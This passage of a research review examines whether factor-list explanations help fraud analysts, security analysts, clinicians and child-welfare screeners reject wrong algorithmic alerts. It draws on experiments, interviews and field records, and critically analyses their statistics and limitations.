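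The other measures do not settle this. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. The last column counts every change of mind after reading an explanation, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, but gives no figure for this.

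The published statistics probably overstate how certain the differences are. Each person judged only four alerts per style, so one answer changed their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Chance alone would normally make individual results vary by about 22 points, but the reported test implies unexplained variation of only about 9. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but does not report rotating the alerts among them, so some styles may have had easier alerts. Rajhans calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

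*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on a survey and interviews with security analysts, but it also describes a comparison of two interfaces. Analysts reviewed ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations from CORTEX, a proposed system that adjusts the amount of detail to the analyst's role. Average review time was 3.3 minutes with CORTEX and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations, and self-reported mental workload was 18% lower with CORTEX.

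The comparison also found that analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% with the basic explanations. This agreement is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because an analyst who trusts a confident false alert counts as a success. Rastogi and colleagues don't report the number of analysts or their error rates. Both interfaces included explanations, so the comparison doesn't measure what explanations add to an alert.

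### An aid that is right at some times and wrong at others

Reviewers also learn from an aid's past mistakes. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) showed participants a sequence of simulated security alerts with AI recommendations, some of which were misleading. Participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional security analysts. Every recommendation came with a brief explanation and signs of how confident the AI was in it.

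Malamas and Koutras describe two main patterns. Some participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often and spent less time on each as the session went on. Others saw a misleading recommendation early and remained sceptical, frequently overriding the AI even after it became more accurate. The second pattern resembles blanket scepticism, since these participants also doubted correct recommendations.

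These findings are hard to weigh because Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any effect sizes. They also attribute lasting scepticism to early exposure to errors, yet they gave everyone the same alerts in the same order, so everyone should have had the same exposure. Participants may have differed in whether they noticed the errors, or some may have been more sceptical from the start.

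Beck and colleagues did vary early errors and found no such lasting effect among online workers. A convincing test with security analysts would also randomly assign them to aids with different error rates, and show explanations to only half of each group.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The largest of these experiments tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was to be a cause.

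Each clinician was to judge two cases unaided and six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had made systematically biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were image-based, which usually means that they highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model.

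Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that level.

| Source of the predictions | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the standard model's benefit. Explanations reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the reduction was not significant, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have undone less than two thirds of the loss, so the explanations did not fully protect clinicians.

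There was also no sign that explanations made clinicians more gullible. If explanations had only increased agreement with the AI, they should have lowered accuracy further with the biased model, but estimated accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both models. Explanations could still have moderately raised or lowered accuracy with the biased model.

The clinicians' knowledge of the task, which Chen and colleagues consider necessary for recognising a model's errors, was not enough. This may be because a highlighted area of an X-ray shows where the model's evidence came from but not what the model inferred from it. A factor list might name a laboratory result or the patient's age, which a clinician could challenge more directly, but the trial did not include one.

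A smaller experiment with brain scans also found little benefit from highlighting. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and an explanation. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the explanation added. The last increase was not significant, and practice may account for some of it because the explanation always came last.

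*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports more favourable results for explanations, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. Any explanation that made clinicians agree with the advice more often would therefore have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians might perform worse with an algorithm that makes mistakes.

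### Anchoring on an AI's estimate

A wrong answer may also sway reviewers who don't accept it outright. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people to give too much weight to a figure they have already seen. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in their pathology experiment by comparing the experts' estimates of tumour cells with and without the AI.

They modelled each expert's final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44), so a final estimate was typically about 4.4 points higher when the AI's was 10 points higher. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%.

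That shift matters because the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts who had disagreed with the AI when working alone moved to its side of this threshold. The move corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. The 38 harmful changes give the 7% automation bias rate mentioned at the start.

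That rate is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes estimates for which this kind of error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. But the experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, may cross the threshold without any influence from the AI.

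Anchoring on the AI can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often reduces error. Without time pressure, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. They also relied on the AI less when its estimates were poor, a limited form of selective scepticism, but those estimates still influenced them.

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

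The AI's estimates always came with example images and markings on the cells it had detected, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the estimate itself. A fraud analyst could similarly anchor on a score of 0.91, with or without a list of factors beside it.

Software could also withhold predictions that are likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in another experiment on acute respiratory failure, but did not compare explanations. The researchers assumed that the software could identify potentially harmful predictions, and hid them from the clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. A bank that hid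 doubtful alerts would risk similar omissions, and would first need a reliable way to tell which alerts to hide.

### How the results compare with the fraud studies

The table sets the main experiments beside the second fraud study, which had the realistic base rate.

| Study | Reviewers | Explanation | How often the aid was wrong | Group or condition without explanations | Effect of explanations on accepting wrong advice |
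|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Factor lists | Not directly comparable; 85% of payments were honest | Yes | Stopped about as many honest payments or fewer, but caught fewer frauds |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 security students | Written description of the flaw | 2 of 6 alerts | Yes | Upheld 4 of 10 false alerts, compared with 5 of 10 |
| Rajhans | 12 security analysts, 12 students | Rationale, counterfactual or hybrid | Not reported | Yes, confidence only | Not reported |
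| Malamas and Koutras | People with technical experience | Brief explanation | Not reported | No | Not tested |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Image-based | Biased model in 3 of 6 cases | Yes | Accuracy 2.3 points higher with the biased model, not significant |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Example images and marked cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | No | Not tested |

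The clinical trial deserves the most weight because it was large and randomised and included a model that the researchers knew to be faulty. In this trial, as in the fraud studies, explanations did not reliably protect professionals from a system's mistakes. Rajhans's result is more encouraging but hard to interpret without separate error rates.

The comparison is weaker evidence about factor lists themselves, since only the fraud study in the table tested them. None of the experiments outside fraud reported a share of false alerts as high as the 85% in the invented queue. Explanations that help people confirm true alerts would look more useful in these experiments than in such a queue.

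The stricter criterion seen with factor lists in the fraud study may not carry over to other explanations. In Sun's experiment, students with explanations were slightly readier to uphold alerts, with a criterion of about −0.39 compared with −0.26, although a difference this small could easily be chance. The fraud lists could also include factors in the customer's favour, while every vulnerability description supported the alert. One-sided explanations might make reviewers readier to uphold alerts, and two-sided ones might make them less ready, but testing this would require showing both kinds for the same alerts.

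## Interviews, surveys and records of systems in use

Participants in an experiment see the explanation whether they want it or not and have little else to do, but analysts at work can ignore it. Interviews and surveys show whether analysts want factor lists, and logs from systems in use show whether they open them.

### What security analysts ask for

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one Norwegian security operations centre. They first asked what makes an alert good or bad, then showed the interviewees two kinds of alert about reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for weak points. The first came from a hand-written rule that raises an alert when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The second came from a neural network. The interviewees saw this second alert with no explanation,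 with SHAP and with LIME. Each explanation was a table of the three most influential features, with a short text on how to read it and a summary of the training data.

The interviewees found the rule-based alert easy to understand. They thought the neural network's alert gave a better overview of the data but required more skill, and they did not expect either kind to be faster to analyse. One interviewee was more enthusiastic and said SHAP and LIME pointed to values they would never have thought to check.

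That is an attraction, but an analyst who has never considered a feature is poorly placed to judge whether it matters. The second feature in the SHAP table was "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, with a value of 254. In a public training dataset, such a value might reflect how the dataset's creators generated their attacks and have little to do with attacks elsewhere. Nobody in the interviews had to pick out a false alert, so the answers do not show whether the tables would have helped analysts do so.

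Many of the interviewees' requests were for context that no attribution contains. They wanted to know which machines were internal, where the sensor sat in the network, what earlier analysts had concluded about the same type of alert, and how often the rule or model had been right. Many also wanted to understand how the model worked in general, which Eriksson and Grov had expected to interest only data scientists.

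For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. They asked which tools the participants used, how machine learning compared with hand-written rules, and whether four kinds of explanation would help. The table shows how many participants expected each kind to help and how many had already seen it in a security tool.

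| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| The model's confidence | 14 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Similar past examples | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

Most of these opinions are therefore predictions about something the participants had never used. Mink and colleagues' supplementary materials also list alert analysis as a task for only four participants, while eight did reverse engineering and eight assessed systems for vulnerabilities.

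The participants mainly wanted explanations for checking whether the model was right (ten participants) and for understanding the attack (nine). One worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Another did not know anyone who reacts to an alert without investigating it first, which suggests that an explanation would add a step to the work without replacing one. Most participants considered the tools' errors, especially false alerts, a key obstacle to using machine learning. Better explanations would not reduce the number of false alerts.

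An industry survey found similar preferences. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, asked security analysts, incident responders and engineers how they prioritise alerts, what frustrates them and which explanations they wanted, and showed them two mock dashboards. Respondents were most interested in confidence scores, attack attribution (links to known attackers, methods or past incidents) and the contribution of each feature. Most had not yet adopted tools with built-in explanations, and many had little or no experience of SHAP or LIME.

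The survey is weak evidence of how common these preferences are. It drew 236 responses, but people had used generative AI to write some of them. Three graduate researchers sorted the responses and kept only those they judged to be written by humans. Rastogi and colleagues do not report how many were left, or what percentage of respondents chose each feature.

### A pilot that logged what analysts opened

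In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US describe a pilot that gave a security team the kind of explanation these practitioners said they wanted. Eleven analysts reviewed alerts about suspicious files, which a classifier had labelled malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP to list the ten features that had most influenced each label, with red bars for features typical of malware and green bars for features typical of harmless files.

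To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers added code to the file-scanning software to record when someone clicked on the explanation or moved the cursor over it. Other scripts extracted existing records from the incident-tracking system, such as who had viewed an alert and whether the team had promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. The researchers then combined the two sets of records for each file and replaced user names with codes.

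The data cover 36 days before the launch and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them. Analysts opened an older explanation tool for 2 of 9 events before the launch, and the new one for 2 of 8 after it. With so few events, the true rate after the launch could be from about 3% to 65%, but there is no sign that the new tool attracted much interest.

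Nyre-Yu and colleagues also conclude that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of decisions. However, their published tables show whether analysts agreed with the classifier, rather than whether they were accurate. The analysts agreed with it in all nine events before the launch. After the launch, the classifier gave a definite answer in seven events, and the analysts agreed in six of them.

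A larger gap is that the figures on explanations cover only the promoted events. The paper does not report how often analysts opened an explanation for the 2,817 alerts they did not promote. If a factor list helps analysts reject false alerts, the effect should appear mainly among those.

The researchers give several reasons for the low use. The classifier's label appeared in the analysts' main dashboard, but the explanation was in a separate program, inside an expandable menu. Some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the single day of training. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" were hard to understand. Most importantly, checking the classifier's reasoning was not part of the analysts' job. They had several detection systems, which often gave conflicting results, and could look at the suspicious file itself, so working out why one system had produced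 its result was not an efficient way to decide.

The first three problems are fixable, so the pilot does not show that analysts would ignore a clear list next to the score. The last is harder to fix, and it also fits the information account, because the analysts could examine the file themselves.

After the pilot, the researchers interviewed three people who maintained the models. These maintainers had to find wrong predictions and decide what to add to the training data, so they had more reason than alert reviewers to study the model's logic. A factor list may therefore be more useful for repairing a fraud model than for reviewing its alerts.

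The team also sent the 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one completed it. The analysts who answer a survey at a busy review desk may mostly be those with time or strong opinions.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Factor lists are supposed to give analysts reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how good analysts' own reasons are. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a working security centre in the German-speaking part of Europe reviewed six cases from the centre's past alerts. They had their usual tools and access rights but saw no AI explanations. They had 30 minutes to classify each case as a true or false alert and write down why.

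Three reviewers assessed the written reasons. They counted a reason as correct if it showed an understanding of what had caused the alert or would be useful to another analyst, so they did not count "This is suspicious".

| Case | Type of alert | Correct decisions | Correct decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security software | False | 12 of 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from software developers | False | 11 of 12 | 1 |
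| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 of 12 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 of 12 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 of 12 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | True | 10 of 12 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%). According to the paper's overall figures, they also gave a correct reason in 22 of those 60 (37%), although the last column of the table adds up to 23. Another 35 correct decisions came with a wrong or vague reason, and 3 came with none. The abstract gives 39% rather than 37%, apparently because it leaves out those three. A footnote describes the Windows case as a true alarm, but the rest of the paper treats it as a false one.

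The gap was clearest for the developer traffic, where eleven analysts recognised a false alert but only one explained that a firewall rule specifically allowed the traffic. Some of the others said it just looked normal. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition and experience, but accept that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly, especially with only five minutes per case.

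In this study, a missing or poor written reason was only a weak sign of a mistake, which matters for any bank that uses such reasons to check its analysts. A supervisor who returned every decision without a sound reason would have returned 50 of the 72, and 38 of those 50 (76%) were correct, compared with 83% of all decisions.

A sound reason looks like a better sign, because every decision that came with one was correct. The reviewers' rules partly guaranteed this, since a reason could not count as correct if the decision was wrong, although the reviewers did read the reasons given for wrong decisions and found none valid. They also knew the true cause of each alert, whereas a supervisor on a fraud desk usually does not and can judge only whether the reason sounds plausible.

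A factor list would make plausible reasons easier to produce. Some analysts in the study copied the alert's name or the system's output into the answer box, and the reviewers rejected those answers. With a factor list, an analyst could copy "new payee, unfamiliar phone, unusually large amount", which is specific enough for the reviewers to accept whether the alert is true or false. The written reasons would then look better without any change in the analysts' judgement.

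Under a stricter rule, analysts would have to give a fact that is not on the list, such as the result of a call to the customer. The bank would need to apply the rule to both dismissed and upheld alerts, because extra work for only one of these decisions could shift the analysts' criterion, as it apparently did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

### Erroneous scores in child-welfare screening

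Child-welfare agencies in the US also use scores to help decide which cases to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and either "screen in" a report for investigation or record it without investigation. Since August 2016, a model has scored each report from 1 to 20 based on past records about the family. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is among the highest, the software displays a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

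For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the workers saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how people respond to incorrect scores. They recalculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but their choices followed its score more closely afterwards. Among the cases that warranted the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

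But they did not follow it blindly. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They also screened in 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The pattern was weaker for other scores that were too high.

Later investigations support the workers' judgement. In the same 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Allegheny County (2024) states that investigators never see the score, so they could not have been deferring to it.

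This looks like selective scepticism in a working system that displayed only a score, with no explanation. But it does not prove that workers noticed the errors. They had the caller's account and the family's full records, so they would have treated high-risk families as high-risk even if they had ignored a low score completely.

De-Arteaga and colleagues see two effects a factor list might have had. Workers might have spotted the fault, for example by noticing "previous referrals: 0" for a family they knew had several. Or they might have trusted the list as a summary and stopped looking at the original records, which would have led to more omission errors. We cannot tell from the records which is more likely. The effect may depend largely on experience, because these workers had learned to assess cases before the tool existed.

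### A factor display for child-welfare screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a factor list for similar decisions in a Colorado county. They worked with 19 social workers and supervisors for a year. In a practice session, screeners saw real past cases with a score but no explanation, and they tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own view. One team said it wanted to know how the model had arrived at the score.

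The researchers then designed several displays, including a list of factors with their SHAP values, a what-if tool for testing the effect of changing a factor, and charts of the factors in earlier cases with the same score. Thirteen screeners tried these on up to seven cases each. They called the factor list helpful in 91.8% of 73 case reviews, the charts in 20.5% and the what-if tool in 16.4%.

This is the strongest endorsement of factor lists in any of these studies, but it provides little evidence about decisions. The written descriptions came from real reports with the names changed, but the researchers had generated the factor values artificially to protect privacy. The screeners could not have learned anything true about the family from the list, and they still found it helpful. Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were good, since there were no real outcomes to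 compare them with.

Of the 53 answers from screeners that the researchers analysed, 10 suggest that the screener trusted the model more because the score matched their intuition, and another 3 suggest that it was because the explanation did. Eight answers named specific factors on the list. The confirmation account predicts this pattern.

The list of factors occasionally prompted doubt. One screener objected that it showed two parents' missing dates of birth as a strong protective factor. But the researchers saw no sign that people used explanations to correct the model's reasoning. Screeners tended to disregard the model altogether when they thought it was wrong about a case.

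The Sibyl team has since adapted the system for engineers who monitor wind turbines, and describes the work in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (2023).

### Warnings about hospital patients

Some hospital warning systems also list contributing factors. Zytek and colleagues mention Prescience, which estimates the risk that a patient under anaesthetic will run short of oxygen in the next five minutes and displays the SHAP value of each factor. An anaesthetist can act on some of these factors straight away, for example by changing the ventilator settings, whereas a fraud analyst can't change the age of an account.

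This makes such warnings more useful but their records harder to interpret, because successful treatment makes a true alert look false. In an invented example, a ward receives 200 deterioration alerts, and 100 of the patients would get worse without treatment. With only a score, the staff act early enough to prevent 30 of these deteriorations, so the records show 70, or 35% of alerts. With a factor list, they prevent 50, so the records show 50, or 25%. The list has helped patients, but the alerts would look less accurate to anyone judging them by these records.

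Comparing alerts that staff opened with those they ignored does not solve this. Nurses are more likely to open an alert about a patient who already looks ill, and such patients may do worse however good the explanation is.

### Why people may want lists that do not help them

Professionals in the second fraud study felt more confident when they had factor lists, but they did not make better decisions. Interviews suggest why people might ask for such lists.

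Interviewees can ask for an explanation without giving anything up, but at work, reading one takes time that the analyst could spend on the file or the customer's history. The practitioners who told Mink and colleagues that highlighted features would help did not have to give up time to read them, but the Sandia analysts did.

People may also want explanations for reasons other than telling true alerts from false ones. Some of Mink's participants hoped to learn about new attacks or improve their models. One thought that showing the evidence would make results more convincing to customers, which would help the company selling the tool even if the results were wrong. A bank might also want factor lists for its case files. These benefits can be real, but d' would not measure them.

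Analysts can also notice a real difficulty but misjudge its cause. Many participants in the study by Moosmann and colleagues complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or the company's database of machines. They had trouble finding it under time pressure. Adding more information to the screen, including a list of attributions, could make it even harder to find. A pointer to the right record might help, and a factor list sometimes provides one.

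The Sandia analysts rarely opened their explanations, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had read them. Low use limits a tool's total benefit, but it isn't a measure of how much the tool helps each person who uses it.

### Why field records rarely isolate the explanation

Organisations usually introduce a score and its explanation together, so before-and-after records show only their combined effect. Even good field studies in child welfare have this limitation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western US where a technical constraint let screening teams see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. They compared about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, adjusting for existing differences between the two sessions.

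With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were modest and faded over time, so a short pilot might have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

*Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, goes further by randomising access to a similar tool in a field experiment. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the tool improved the accuracy of child-protection decisions and reduced the number of injuries that hospitals reported. This is good evidence that a predictive tool can help people make real decisions. But both studies compared having the tool with not having it, so neither shows what a list of factors adds to a score.

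A bank could adapt either design by showing the score for every alert but the factor list for only a random half. It would also need to investigate a sample of dismissed alerts, or it would never learn about many of the frauds that analysts let through.

Even this test would be difficult if analysts rarely opened the list. Suppose analysts uphold 40% of false alerts, and reading the list reduces that to 30%. If they read it for every alert, the bank needs about 350 false alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they open it for only a quarter of alerts, as in the Sandia pilot, the average falls only to 37.5%, and the bank needs about 6,000 in each group. Comparing only the alerts for which analysts opened the list could bias the result, because they may open it mainly for hard cases. In the Sandia pilot, analysts opened the new explanation for two events, and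 one of these was the only event that the classifier had labelled uncertain.

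## Experiments that change how the explanation is shown

A bank that explains its alerts to analysts must still decide when to show each explanation, what to include and how to display it. Researchers have compared many of these choices, mostly in experiments with online workers. Several changes made people accept wrong advice less often, but they usually also slowed people down or led them to reject correct advice more often.

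### Deciding before seeing the reasons

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they take advice on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. In one, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

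The 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less. A simulated AI made suggestions, naming the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Each suggestion was explained by the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
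|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore reduced acceptance of right suggestions by only about 5 points, compared with 16 points for wrong ones, which raises d' from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. This looks like selective scepticism, and it would be more useful in a queue of mostly false alerts than in an experiment where the AI is usually right. Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

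The three versions did not differ significantly, so a bank could choose the one that takes analysts the least time. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 alerts would add more than eight hours of waiting. Participants also rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64).

People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. Forcing cut the rate at which this group followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But in both groups, the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from under 10% to over 25%.

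A fraud desk can use only part of this method, because an analyst who receives an alert already knows that the model has flagged the case. The bank can still withhold the score and the factor list until the analyst has formed a view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing a model's coefficients did no harm when people had made their own estimates first. But experts who judge first may rely too little on the model. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first made less use of an AI's advice, although the AI was more accurate.

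De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) showed only part of the explanation to participants who were finding the shortest route through a network or correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but the effect varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy thinking. The method may not work for factor lists, because analysts can't work out the missing lines by looking at the payment, whereas a person can complete a partial route by adding up the remaining distances.

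It is also unclear whether any of these effects last. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most tests of cognitive forcing have lasted a single session. An analyst who has to enter a first opinion a hundred times a day might start clicking the same button every time.

### Evidence to check instead of a verdict

A bank can also change what it shows analysts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared showing people raw evidence with showing them an AI's verdict and reasoning. People judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers could show or hide each of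 these parts.

The experiment had ten versions, with about 72 people in each. The main results cover the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so they resemble the payments with middling scores that fraud analysts usually see.

| Shown to the rater | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
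| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing the evidence alone raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). If every answer that matched the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, even when the rater had not seen the verdict, d' was roughly 0.85 with no help and 1.2 with the evidence.

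Raters could search the web without the assistant, so the quotations mainly saved them from having to find the right page. A quotation can also be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, which may be why the evidence remained useful when the verdict was wrong. On a fraud desk, the equivalent would be the record of when and where the customer registered the phone, whereas an attribution of +0.24 is closer to the AI's reasoning.

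The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool had an unaided accuracy of 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647), and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help (p = 0.004). Fraud analysts resemble these practised raters more than the beginners, so a bank should not count on a gain from showing evidence, and it has a stronger reason to avoid confident verdicts.

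Jain and colleagues also tested dividing the sentences between the AI and people. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and to 91.3% when those people had the evidence. People's decisions were the majority vote of several raters per sentence, and having several people review every doubtful payment would be expensive.

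### Reasons for and against

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it. Miller would drop the recommendation and have the system give evidence for and against each possibility the person is considering. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that this takes more mental effort, which may be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale, and a queue of 1,000 alerts may be such a case.

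Le and colleagues put the idea into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight = ln [P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false)]

Suppose, among a bank's alerts, the payee is new in 60% of the frauds and 20% of the honest payments. A new payee then has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of fraud. It triples the odds, which raises the chance of fraud from the base rate of 15% to about 35%. If 10% of the frauds and 25% of the honest payments come from accounts as old as this one, the account's age has a weight of ln 0.4, or about −0.9. Adding it lowers the chance of fraud to about 17%.

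These weights show how strongly each fact is linked to fraud, whereas an attribution shows how much the fact moved the model's score. Adding the weights is correct only if the facts are independent of each other, both among frauds and among honest payments. New phones and new payees may often occur together when a thief takes over an account, and the sum would then count some evidence twice.

In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the 12 houses. One group saw the prediction with the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges. The values of d' come from the published averages.

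| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence only for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| d' | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the model's prediction made participants in both groups agree with it less, but only those who could compare all three price ranges became better at telling when the model was right. They took no longer than the others. However, they were still misled when all the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price. Fraud analysts face the same problem when an honest customer's payment looks fraudulent because the customer is travelling.

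Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. The evidence for and against came from SHAP values, shown as bar charts and text. The score in the table is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

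| Help | Score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in score were not significant (p = 0.154), but the groups with evidence took significantly longer than those with no help or only a recommendation. When people had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened both sides in every round. People with AI help mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when they described how they decided. Kornowicz suggests they may have left some of the thinking to the AI.

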